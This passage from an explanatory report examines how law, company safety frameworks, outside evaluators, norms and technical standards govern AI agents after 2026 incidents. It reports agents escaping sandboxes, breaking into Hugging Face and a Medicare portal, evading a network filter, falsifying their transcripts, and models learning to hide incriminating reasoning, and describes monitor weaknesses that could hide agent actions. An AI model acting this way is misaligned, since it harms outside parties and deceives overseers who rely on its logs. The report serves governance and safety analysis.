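The Australian review recommends that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would avoid the question of intent. A company would commit the offence if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. A court would examine the company's precautions, such as whether it had an outbound network barrier, whether anyone read the alerts, and who could stop a run. The presence or absence of technical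 constraints would be evidence of whether the company had taken reasonable steps.

Victims can sue without proving a crime. In negligence, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that the law recognises. An American judge, Learned Hand, expressed the idea of reasonable care as a comparison in a 1947 case about a barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

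*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. In a made-up example, a second network barrier costs $1 million and would prevent a 5% chance of a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $2.5 million, so a careful company builds the barrier. Courts rarely have numbers like these, but the comparison identifies what they would argue about.

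It also suggests that OpenAI is in a weaker position over Hugging Face than over the Medicare portal. By 5 July, its staff had seen agents reach the internet, move around the internal network and take control of a shared service. After that, it was hard to argue that *P* was low, and keeping the evaluations off for longer would have been a small burden compared with the harm of a break-in at another company. OpenAI could reply that its responders did not yet understand what the agents were doing, and that Hugging Face had left credentials exposed. Courts in many places reduce damages when the victim was also careless.

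Victims may also struggle to show a loss that the law recognises. Courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial harm, and the Medicare intrusion seems to have caused little beyond the cost of investigating and repairing the portal. The American hacking statute lets some victims sue, but it expressly excludes claims for negligent design of software. Damages therefore give companies only a weak reason to fix a boundary after a near miss. They may also deter too little when a disaster is very large, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

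Some legislators and tribunals have at least refused to let defendants avoid liability by blaming the AI system. A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave the customer wrong information about a fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

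Those rules do not settle how to divide responsibility when several companies are involved. Kolt (2025), in *Challenges in Governing AI Agents*, asks how courts will divide liability among users, developers and intermediaries, and whether an agent's actions will bind the user who instructed it. If the date-fixing agent corrupts a client's records, the developer who gave it access, the company that trained the model and the supplier of a faulty tool could each blame the others. Logs that record which agent took each action, and for which user, would make such a dispute much easier to decide.

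Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, consumers don't have to prove that a manufacturer was careless to hold it liable for a defective product. The directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and recognised damage includes the destruction of personal data that the owner doesn't use for work. A European family whose desktop agent deleted 15 years of photos could bring a claim, but would have to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The directive doesn't help when a company's unreleased agent attacks a stranger, because the company hasn't put that agent on the market.

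### Models that never reach the market

The same condition weakens the AI Act. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Article 55's duty to report serious incidents starts when a provider places a model on the market. OpenAI had released neither the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face nor the model behind the Medicare intrusion.

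The gap comes from how the EU wrote the law. The Act's scope provision, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. That exclusion made sense for a law about products, because an unfinished medical device in a laboratory rarely injures anyone outside the building. An AI agent under test can harm people outside within minutes if its sandbox has a flaw, and its developer may have switched off the safeguards that customers would get.

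California's law handles this better, since it applies to a developer that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, whether or not it sells the model. Large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks. OpenAI's framework reflects these requirements only narrowly. It covers models deployed externally and, "in some cases", internal models that might circumvent oversight. An outsider cannot tell from that phrase which internal models qualify.

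If the law closed the gap completely by counting every experiment as deployment, a university testing a small model would face the same paperwork as a company running thousands of agents with hacking tools. A narrower rule could depend on what the agent can do and reach. For example, it could apply when a highly capable model runs with its safeguards off on a network with any route to the outside. Such a rule would probably have covered the ExploitGym runs and exempted most laboratory work.

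### Time, expertise and borders

Law also works more slowly than the agents. OpenAI's agents got around a repaired service in less than two days, while Australia expects to introduce its bill about a year after the Medicare intrusion, and the EU's high-risk duties will start more than three years after the Act was adopted. Some delay is useful, because legislators who react to one incident may write a rule that fits only that incident. Until new laws take effect, officials can use some existing powers. The Next Web notes that 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena. Neither step makes an agent safer immediately, but investigators and claimants will need the preserved records later.

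Those investigators need to understand what they receive. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the capable people were in the government's plan, a question that applies well beyond Australia. A regulator that receives a log of a million agent actions has to know which ones matter and whether the agent could have altered the log. If it can't find out, it will rely on the company's explanation, much as it would have without the law. Placing evaluators inside companies helps only if governments can hire people with skills that AI companies also want.

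The Medicare incident crossed a border in seconds, but the call that Australia's signals intelligence agency helped arrange with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco was set for five days later. Australia can regulate companies that do business there, and it hopes that hosting more AI training will give it greater influence over them. A country without a large market or data centres has less bargaining power. The committee suggested that companies training models abroad could meet Australian requirements through evaluations by the international network of AI safety institutes. That would spare countries from repeating the work, if the evaluating institute has the necessary access and the legal power to report what it finds. The American federal government has so far preferred a voluntary White House accord.

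### Should a statute name the technology?

A legislature could require sandboxes and runtime monitors instead of vaguely defined outcomes. An inspector could then check whether a company had installed them, and a small company would know what to buy. A duty to achieve "appropriate" robustness gives inspectors and small companies little help.

OpenAI would have complied with a law that only required a sandbox, because its agents ran in one. The failure was in a shared service that the network rules treated as trusted, and legislators are unlikely to anticipate such a detail. A more specific law would go out of date. In 2025, for example, a legislature might have required agents to run in an ordinary virtual machine, which was a cautious choice at the time. By September 2026, as the Trail of Bits test indicated, that was no longer enough against a model skilled at hacking. Companies would still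 have had to pay for the required design, and some would have treated it as sufficient.

The right design also varies with the product, which is why Anthropic uses three different sandboxes. Requiring the strongest one everywhere would make some products unusable, and people tend to turn off a sandbox that keeps them from working.

Leaving everything to later standards also has drawbacks, as the EU's postponement shows. A legislature can instead specify what a safeguard must do and leave the engineering open. For a highly capable agent, it could require that rules on outside connections operate beyond the agent's control, that the agent cannot alter its own log, and that a named person can stop it at any hour. Each of these requirements would have been relevant in July. An inspector could test all three without the law naming gVisor or any other product, and a regulator could revise the detailed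 tests as attacks improve. The company would still have to show that its design works on its own systems, including shared services that are easily overlooked.

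## What do company commitments and shared norms add?

A company can adopt rules like these without waiting for a legislature. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has stopped training runs, held back a new model and let outsiders inspect its monitors, and Anthropic has postponed the training of its next model. No law required either company to do this. Self-regulation can take effect within hours, but the company can also change the rules it sets for itself.

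### From a dangerous ability to a required safeguard

Many of these promises appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to specific safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twenty companies had agreed to publish such a framework and that twelve had done so by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies included conditions for stopping a release, and eight included conditions for stopping development.

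Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. Hacking matters most for containment. OpenAI warns that it could be unable to track any of the other risks if a model can get past the company's sandboxes and monitors.

| Hacking threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI promises |
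|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that are good enough for this level |

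Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders. If the group decides that a model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways severe harm could happen, match safeguards to each, and choose how to measure whether those safeguards work. The group then recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

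OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists five arguments that staff could make about harm a model might cause on its own initiative. One is that human and AI oversight detects and stops harmful actions, which is the job of a runtime monitor. Another is that the system's design denies the model the access it would need, which is the job of a sandbox. The others are that the model cannot act alone, has good values or reliably follows instructions. OpenAI calls its examples illustrative, so staff could in principle satisfy the framework without any particular sandbox. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 version, complains that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse.

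The framework also covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face fell far short of that. At the High level, the safeguards against a misbehaving model apply to "large-scale internal deployment", which may not cover an evaluation, even one with more than a thousand agents. OpenAI could arguably have followed its framework in July and still run the test that led to the attack.

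### What OpenAI did when a model approached Critical

After the attack, OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored the work one type at a time. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be Critical at hacking.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the newest models meant for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point and started on 28 August. *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical, and the release began two days later.

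Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development depends on what counts as specifying adequate safeguards. Some training and testing of Astra continued throughout, under what OpenAI called its strictest level of security, while a significant amount of other work stayed paused. If that level was the Critical standard, OpenAI complied. But in 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and on 18 August it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI therefore decided what would satisfy its rule when work on a model already depended on that decision, and outsiders cannot tell whether it chose a strict standard or a convenient one.

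OpenAI strengthened its network barriers and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and the whole sequence of actions.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. A competitor that skips it can use that computing power for research, so every company has a reason to want its rivals to make the same promise.

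In September, an agent in a training run got past one of OpenAI's network filters. The company stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, which was a wider pause than the one in August. It later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, explains that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to try to break out of the research environment. The company cites the Hugging Face attack as the reason not to rely on sandboxing alone.

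OpenAI released a model built for hacking despite its Critical rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted security customers on 5 November and planned to extend access over the following weeks. This fits the framework, which accepts careful selection of users as a safeguard. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Defenders can use that list to repair the kernel, but such flaws could also put sandboxes that share a kernel with the host at risk.

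In the summer, Anthropic halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post on alignment and security.

### How a company changes its promise

Anthropic once made a more general promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that pledge.

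*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains the company's reasoning. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. It has therefore turned some measures into recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard for protecting models against theft. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had.

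The argument has some force, because if one careful company stops and four others carry on, the dangerous model still gets built, possibly by less careful people. But the same reasoning applies to any safeguard that slows a company down, including OpenAI's monitoring, so it sets no limit on the exceptions. A promise to pause is also most useful when the company has the most to lose by pausing. If the company withdraws the promise as that moment approaches, outsiders could never have relied on it much.

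In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess its overall risk, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its goals. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that writes security guidance, found that the roadmap included allowlist controls on outgoing internet connections (CoSAI, 2026). These are presumably for Anthropic's own networks, since its products already have them. Another goal, with a target date of January 2027, is an automated system that detects most sophisticated cyberattacks carried out with Claude. Missing a roadmap goal does not by itself stop a model, whereas lacking a required safeguard was supposed to under the old policy.

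Anthropic has kept revising the policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0, and has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons of successive versions, so outsiders can see what has changed, though they cannot prevent changes.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. Two companies that both honoured such a clause could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But if a third company had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could easily stay more protective than that company, so most of the restraint would come from OpenAI's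 own judgement of overall risk.

The law may not be able to hold OpenAI to its strictest promises. California can penalise a developer that breaks its published framework, but OpenAI has two. It wrote the newer one, the Frontier Governance Framework, to match legal requirements. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If a court treats only the Frontier Governance Framework as the one the law requires, OpenAI remains free to change the *Preparedness Framework*.

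### Why companies move faster, and how far they go alone

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Amodei is an interested party, but the comparison is fair. Lawmakers have to learn what happened, agree on a text and give companies time to comply. OpenAI's managers already had the logs and controlled the computers running the agents, so they could stop the work without persuading anyone outside the company. They could also restart it just as easily.

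On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that he will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January. He called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead in six weeks.

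Anthropic slowed down nine months after removing its promise to do so, which is some evidence that a company can show restraint without a written pledge. But that restraint depends on what the company's leaders think at the time, and they now answer to public shareholders, since Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A one-day price change can have many causes, but investors apparently did not see the delay as a disaster.

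The announcement also gives a rough measure of how far a company will go alone. Amodei argues that voluntary action by individual companies is not enough, and he wants a law that makes developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve later ones. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of what he would require of everyone. Critics reply that tighter regulation could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the rules.

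### Letting outsiders in

A promise is worth more if outsiders can check it. In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

Outsiders have usually tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage, so a pre-release test would not have included it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use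 of a model, which outsiders cannot learn by questioning the model.

OpenAI had already tried a limited outside review of its monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study it. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, and another that might have let Codex agents act with all of their user's permissions. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify this.

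In October, Anthropic admitted six METR researchers on broader terms, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes.

| | OpenAI's summer pilot | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Two, accompanied on site | Six, with office space |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, on devices that stayed on the premises | Work laptops and tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams |
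| What the public gets | A broad summary of a 61-page report | METR's own assessments of risks, incidents and practices |
| Who controls the text | OpenAI could remove sensitive information | Anthropic can request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data |
| Can the evaluators reveal that something is missing? | Not independently | Yes, and they can say whether they think the removal was justified |

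The last row matters because a reader who knows that a company removed something, and that the evaluator objected, can at least ask about it.

METR has already published an unflattering finding about its host, Anthropic. Weeks before the training delay, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

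Six people can still examine only a small part of a large company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He calls the METR arrangement a pilot and suggests judging Anthropic by whether the number of evaluators grows with its models' abilities.

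Evaluators may also have reasons to be lenient. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR's right to publish without Anthropic's permission helps, but a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can decline to renew the arrangement.

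On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that included a commitment to independent external auditors. The accord brought in companies that had made no such pledge of their own, but it has no legal force. Tom's Guide observes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders examine and what they can tell the public.

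A joint promise can also make it easier for a company to retreat from a stronger one. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November and presented them as fulfilling the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements and thinks they may well satisfy the accord, but finds they fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. OpenAI did not mention that pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the programme, which OpenAI calls a first phase, will lead to fuller access.

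### Expectations without a legal duty

Unlike a company's commitments, a norm need not be written down, and nobody has to sign it.

The norm of disclosing incidents promptly helped in July, when OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own test records and find intrusions that might otherwise have stayed hidden. But the norm sets no deadline, and OpenAI knew about the intrusion into the Medicare portal for about a month before telling the agency that ran the portal.

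Software security has a more settled practice for reporting flaws. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the supplier privately, give it limited time to fix the flaw, and then publish. They record the flaw in a public catalogue so that everyone refers to the same one. The Coder executive who tried to score OpenAI's sandbox concluded in TechRadar that nothing comparable exists for sandbox escapes. Companies choose which details to give, and two accounts of similar failures may have little in common. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, calls for common protocols for reporting incidents.

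A newer expectation is that companies will allow independent investigations of incidents. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, and METR then began investigating Anthropic's incidents. METR proposes to examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. A company can refuse, but two leading developers have accepted such investigations, so a refusal by the next one would attract attention.

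Another norm is to withhold a model's chain of thought from the automated graders that score it during training. OpenAI found in 2025 that models penalised for incriminating reasoning learn to hide it. The graders therefore receive only the model's actions and results. Developers use monitors to check the reasoning, but do not use the monitors' findings in training.

If a company commits to keeping a model's reasoning from the grader, the grader can no longer penalise cheating that shows only in the reasoning. The commitment is also hard to enforce by reputation. People eventually notice when a company conceals a break-in, but outsiders can't tell what a grader read without access to the training system. It may be easier to measure how well monitors work. OpenAI now evaluates how reliably they can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment.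 A fall in that measure would be a warning even if nobody knew the cause.

Employees are well placed to notice breaches that outsiders cannot see. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to accept anonymous reports about risks and not to retaliate against staff who go public when internal channels fail. In its framework, OpenAI allows any employee to report a suspected violation and promises to investigate. Because the company investigates itself, this reporting process protects the framework only if staff trust it.

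A norm about the pace of development is still forming. Amodei's September essay calling on the industry to slow down drew support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Endorsing a slowdown is easier than accepting a delay, and Anthropic's training delay is the clearest case so far of a company slowing down without a particular incident forcing it to. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards, though it also argued that competition drives progress and keeps power from becoming concentrated.

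### From norms to technical standards

A norm such as "contain your agents properly" is too vague for an engineer to follow or a customer to check. Standards bodies and industry groups turn such norms into written requirements that people can adopt, test against or put into contracts.

| Document | Who wrote it | What it offers | Is anyone bound by it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, the US government's standards agency | A method for managing AI risk across an organisation | No, it is voluntary |
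| Agentic AI Top 10 and Agent Security Cheat Sheet | OWASP, a non-profit software security community | Lists of threats to agents and ways to reduce them | No |
| Guidance on containing agents | The Coalition for Secure AI, whose founders include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic | Requirements for strong sandboxes and for limits on agents' authority | No, not even its members |
| Agent Sandbox Taxonomy | An open project, still under community review | Scores for seven layers of a sandbox | No |

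The NIST and OWASP documents help companies decide what to worry about, but neither produces a score for a particular sandbox, according to the Coder executive. A company could follow NIST's method faithfully and still overlook a shared service that its network rules mark as trusted.

CoSAI's requirements are closer to what an engineer needs. Its guidance treats a capable agent like an employee with inside access, who might do damage through overzealousness or malice. Several requirements follow from the failures of 2026. A sandbox should raise an alarm when it blocks something, because repeated blocks are evidence that an agent is testing the sandbox's limits. Software should check that the boundary works before each run, which might have revealed the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests. An agent that delegates work should never pass on more authority than it has.

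An Australian user's Claude-powered assistant cancelled a stranger's gym reservation, though no sandbox had failed. The agent had legitimate access to the booking service, which did not check whose reservation it was cancelling. Because of this case, CoSAI wants permissions to specify which person's records an agent may change, as well as which services it may contact.

CoSAI also wants logs in which anyone can detect tampering, without having to trust whoever stores them. One method is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from some data, and each log entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before:

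*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the new entry and *H* is the hash function. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so the log no longer matches a fingerprint that someone published earlier. In August 2026, OCSF, a common format for security logs, gained fields for this kind of evidence. A hash chain would not, however, have exposed the OpenAI agents that made their transcripts show commands they had not run. If the false command is the first thing the log receives, the chain faithfully preserves it. The record has to come from a component the agent cannot influence.

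The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy comes closest to a test a buyer could use. It grades each layer of a sandbox on its strength and on how finely its rules can distinguish between cases. It also sets minimum scores for each type of threat. For example, a sandbox counts as addressing data theft only if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2 out of 4. A company can combine several products and take the highest score at each layer.

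Those rules would have given only partial warning in July. By the Coder executive's estimates, OpenAI's sandbox would have failed the test for data theft because of its credential handling, but its network layer, which failed in July, would have passed. If OpenAI had improved its credential handling and its file boundary was adequate, the sandbox could have passed with the same faulty proxy. Taking the highest score also assumes that a strong product still works when a weaker one fails, which was not true of OpenAI's layers of defence in July.

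The scores are also weak evidence so far. The project has graded 26 products, and TechRadar notes that nearly every grade comes from reading documentation rather than testing the product. However, the project supplies a program that checks a real sandbox against its claimed scores.

The taxonomy is voluntary, but companies could still face pressure to follow it. A hospital could refuse to buy an agent whose credential layer scores below 3, or a court could ask why a company ignored guidance that its competitors followed. The Coder executive's model is the nuclear industry, where American operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute inspects its members' plants, and a poor rating raises what an operator pays for insurance, even though no statute requires a good one. An insurer that wanted to price coverage for AI agents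 the same way would first need scores based on actual tests of their sandboxes.

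## How do technical constraints, law, commitments and norms work together?

A law or a company policy affects what an agent does only after someone turns it into settings on a machine. Someone then has to check that the settings work, and the company needs a reason to keep them on.

Suppose a firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, matches them to orders and sends payments through the firm's bank. Because it handles money and reads strangers' text, its own mistakes and other people's attacks could be expensive.

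### Which duties can become runtime rules?

ISO, the international standards body, and NIST have each published several documents of general guidance on managing AI. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that such standards cannot be converted directly into code. The standards describe responsibilities and ways of managing risk, so a company can comply with one while its agent runs without any meaningful check on its actions.

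Koch instead rewrites each duty as a control with seven parts:

κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, *φ*, *δ*, *ε*, *o*⟩.

Here *a* is whoever acts, *x* the type of action, *r* what the action affects, *φ* the condition that must hold, *δ* the decision (such as allow, deny or ask a person), *ε* the evidence the control leaves, and *o* the owner responsible for the control. For example, a firm may have a duty to pay only approved suppliers. The agent (*a*) makes a payment (*x*) from the firm's account (*r*). The monitor allows it (*δ*) only if the receiving account is on the approved list (*φ*), and saves a signed record of the decision (*ε*). The purchasing department (*o*) is responsible for the list. The record and the owner are easy to leave out, but without them nobody can check later how the rule was applied or know who should correct a wrong entry.

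A runtime monitor is suited to enforcing a duty if it can observe what it needs before the agent acts, the rule is precise, people can tolerate the interruption, and correcting the action afterwards would be too late. Koch applies this test to an agent that drafts purchase orders. The table adapts the results to an agent that pays invoices, with an illustrative limit of €5,000.

| Duty | Can a monitor enforce it? | Where it belongs |
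|---|---|---|
| Pay only approved suppliers | Yes | A restricted supplier list, checked before each payment |
| Get a person's approval above €5,000 | Yes | An approval gate |
| Reach only the systems the job needs (least privilege) | Mostly | Limited credentials, plus checks on particular actions |
| Keep a record of every change the agent makes | Mostly | Logging during the work, storage and review afterwards |
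| Rank suppliers fairly, in a way they can contest | No | The design of the ranking, audits and human review |

A monitor could enforce a substitute for fairness, such as a rule that at least a fifth of all orders go to small suppliers. But a ranking could meet that quota and still be biased against one of those suppliers, and the firm might stop looking for bias once it had the rule. Koch warns against translations that narrow a broad duty into a misleading rule of thumb. Proportionality is just as hard to translate. Whether the agent should withhold a whole €4,000 payment over a €40 overcharge depends on whether the supplier has overcharged before and how badly it needs the money.

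Even a precise rule can leave out part of the duty behind it. The agent could stay under the €5,000 limit by paying a €9,000 invoice in two halves. A running total for each supplier, like the one Ray proposes, would catch this.

Some duties fall on people, and software can take over only part of them. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, for example, staff have to pause the work themselves. The company's September guidelines for training would automate part of this by pausing a training run if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report. People still judge whether the alert is real.

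Koch worked from public summaries of the ISO standards and has not tested the method on deployed agents, so the method is best used to review a design. Koch's most practical advice is to restrict the agent's access before writing any runtime rules. The firm can enforce its supplier list much more easily if the agent has only one way to send money.

### From logs to a safety case

Suppose the agent's log records 40 payments that the monitor refused last month. The monitor could be stopping fraud or blocking honest suppliers, and the count doesn't include any bad payments it allowed.

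A safety case uses evidence like this in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the aerospace and car industries also use it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal that developers of the most capable models should be able to use a safety case to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy.

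| Part of the safety case | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | A forged invoice will not send money to a stranger |
| Argument | The agent can pay only accounts on the approved list, it cannot change the list, and the employees who can change it phone the supplier first |
| Evidence | Tests of the payment check, attempts to make the agent change the list, and records of the phone calls |

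People often leave out the argument that links the evidence to the safety claim. Feakins and colleagues give the example of an AI safety case that claims a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and supports the claim with evidence alone. A reader then cannot tell why passing the tests should rule out attacks they did not include.

The three pieces of evidence in the table do not add up like marks in an exam. Singh and colleagues propose that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than its weakest necessary evidence. If *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the strengths of the pieces of evidence that the claim cannot do without, then

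support for the claim ≤ min(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ).

If the firm has tested the payment check 10,000 times but has no record that anyone phones suppliers, the claim is only as well supported as the assumption that the calls happen, and another 10,000 tests of the payment check would not strengthen it. Similarly, however thoroughly OpenAI had tested its outbound network controls before July, its agents' isolation also depended on the shared package service, so OpenAI could claim no more than the evidence about that service supported.

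The rule also guards against reading too much into a test. A firm that has tried its agent only on invoices in English has little evidence about how it handles invoices in Polish. But someone still has to decide which evidence is necessary, and following the rule will not reveal a dependency that nobody thought of.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It would cover how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the company contains the model and monitors the run. OpenAI wants the documentation to eventually meet the standard of a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

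The procedure in 卜 gives several people a chance to object. A different team member looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

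Asking for a safety case before a training run continues, as well as before a release, partly answers a criticism from Feakins and colleagues. They fault AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model passes its tests. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it did not crash during a test. But OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It is therefore unclear whether an evaluation like the one in July would need a safety case.

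OpenAI has some evidence to put in such a case. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when an agent got past a network filter during training in September, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence than OpenAI's replay of the July incident because it came from a live run. But it is only one incident, and it shows that the monitoring worked after the network boundary had failed.

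A safety case can also become a formality, used to approve what everyone has already decided to do. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety". They also discuss a related objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This objection is a serious one when the team that wants to continue a run also writes the case for it. The dissenting report should help, provided its writer can annoy that team without suffering for it.

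In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz calls the guidelines a good list of aspirations but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. One objection is that they rely on listing risks, and a list leaves out whatever its writers failed to imagine. Mowshowitz would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right, because the attempt is evidence of a problem with the model even when the safeguard works.

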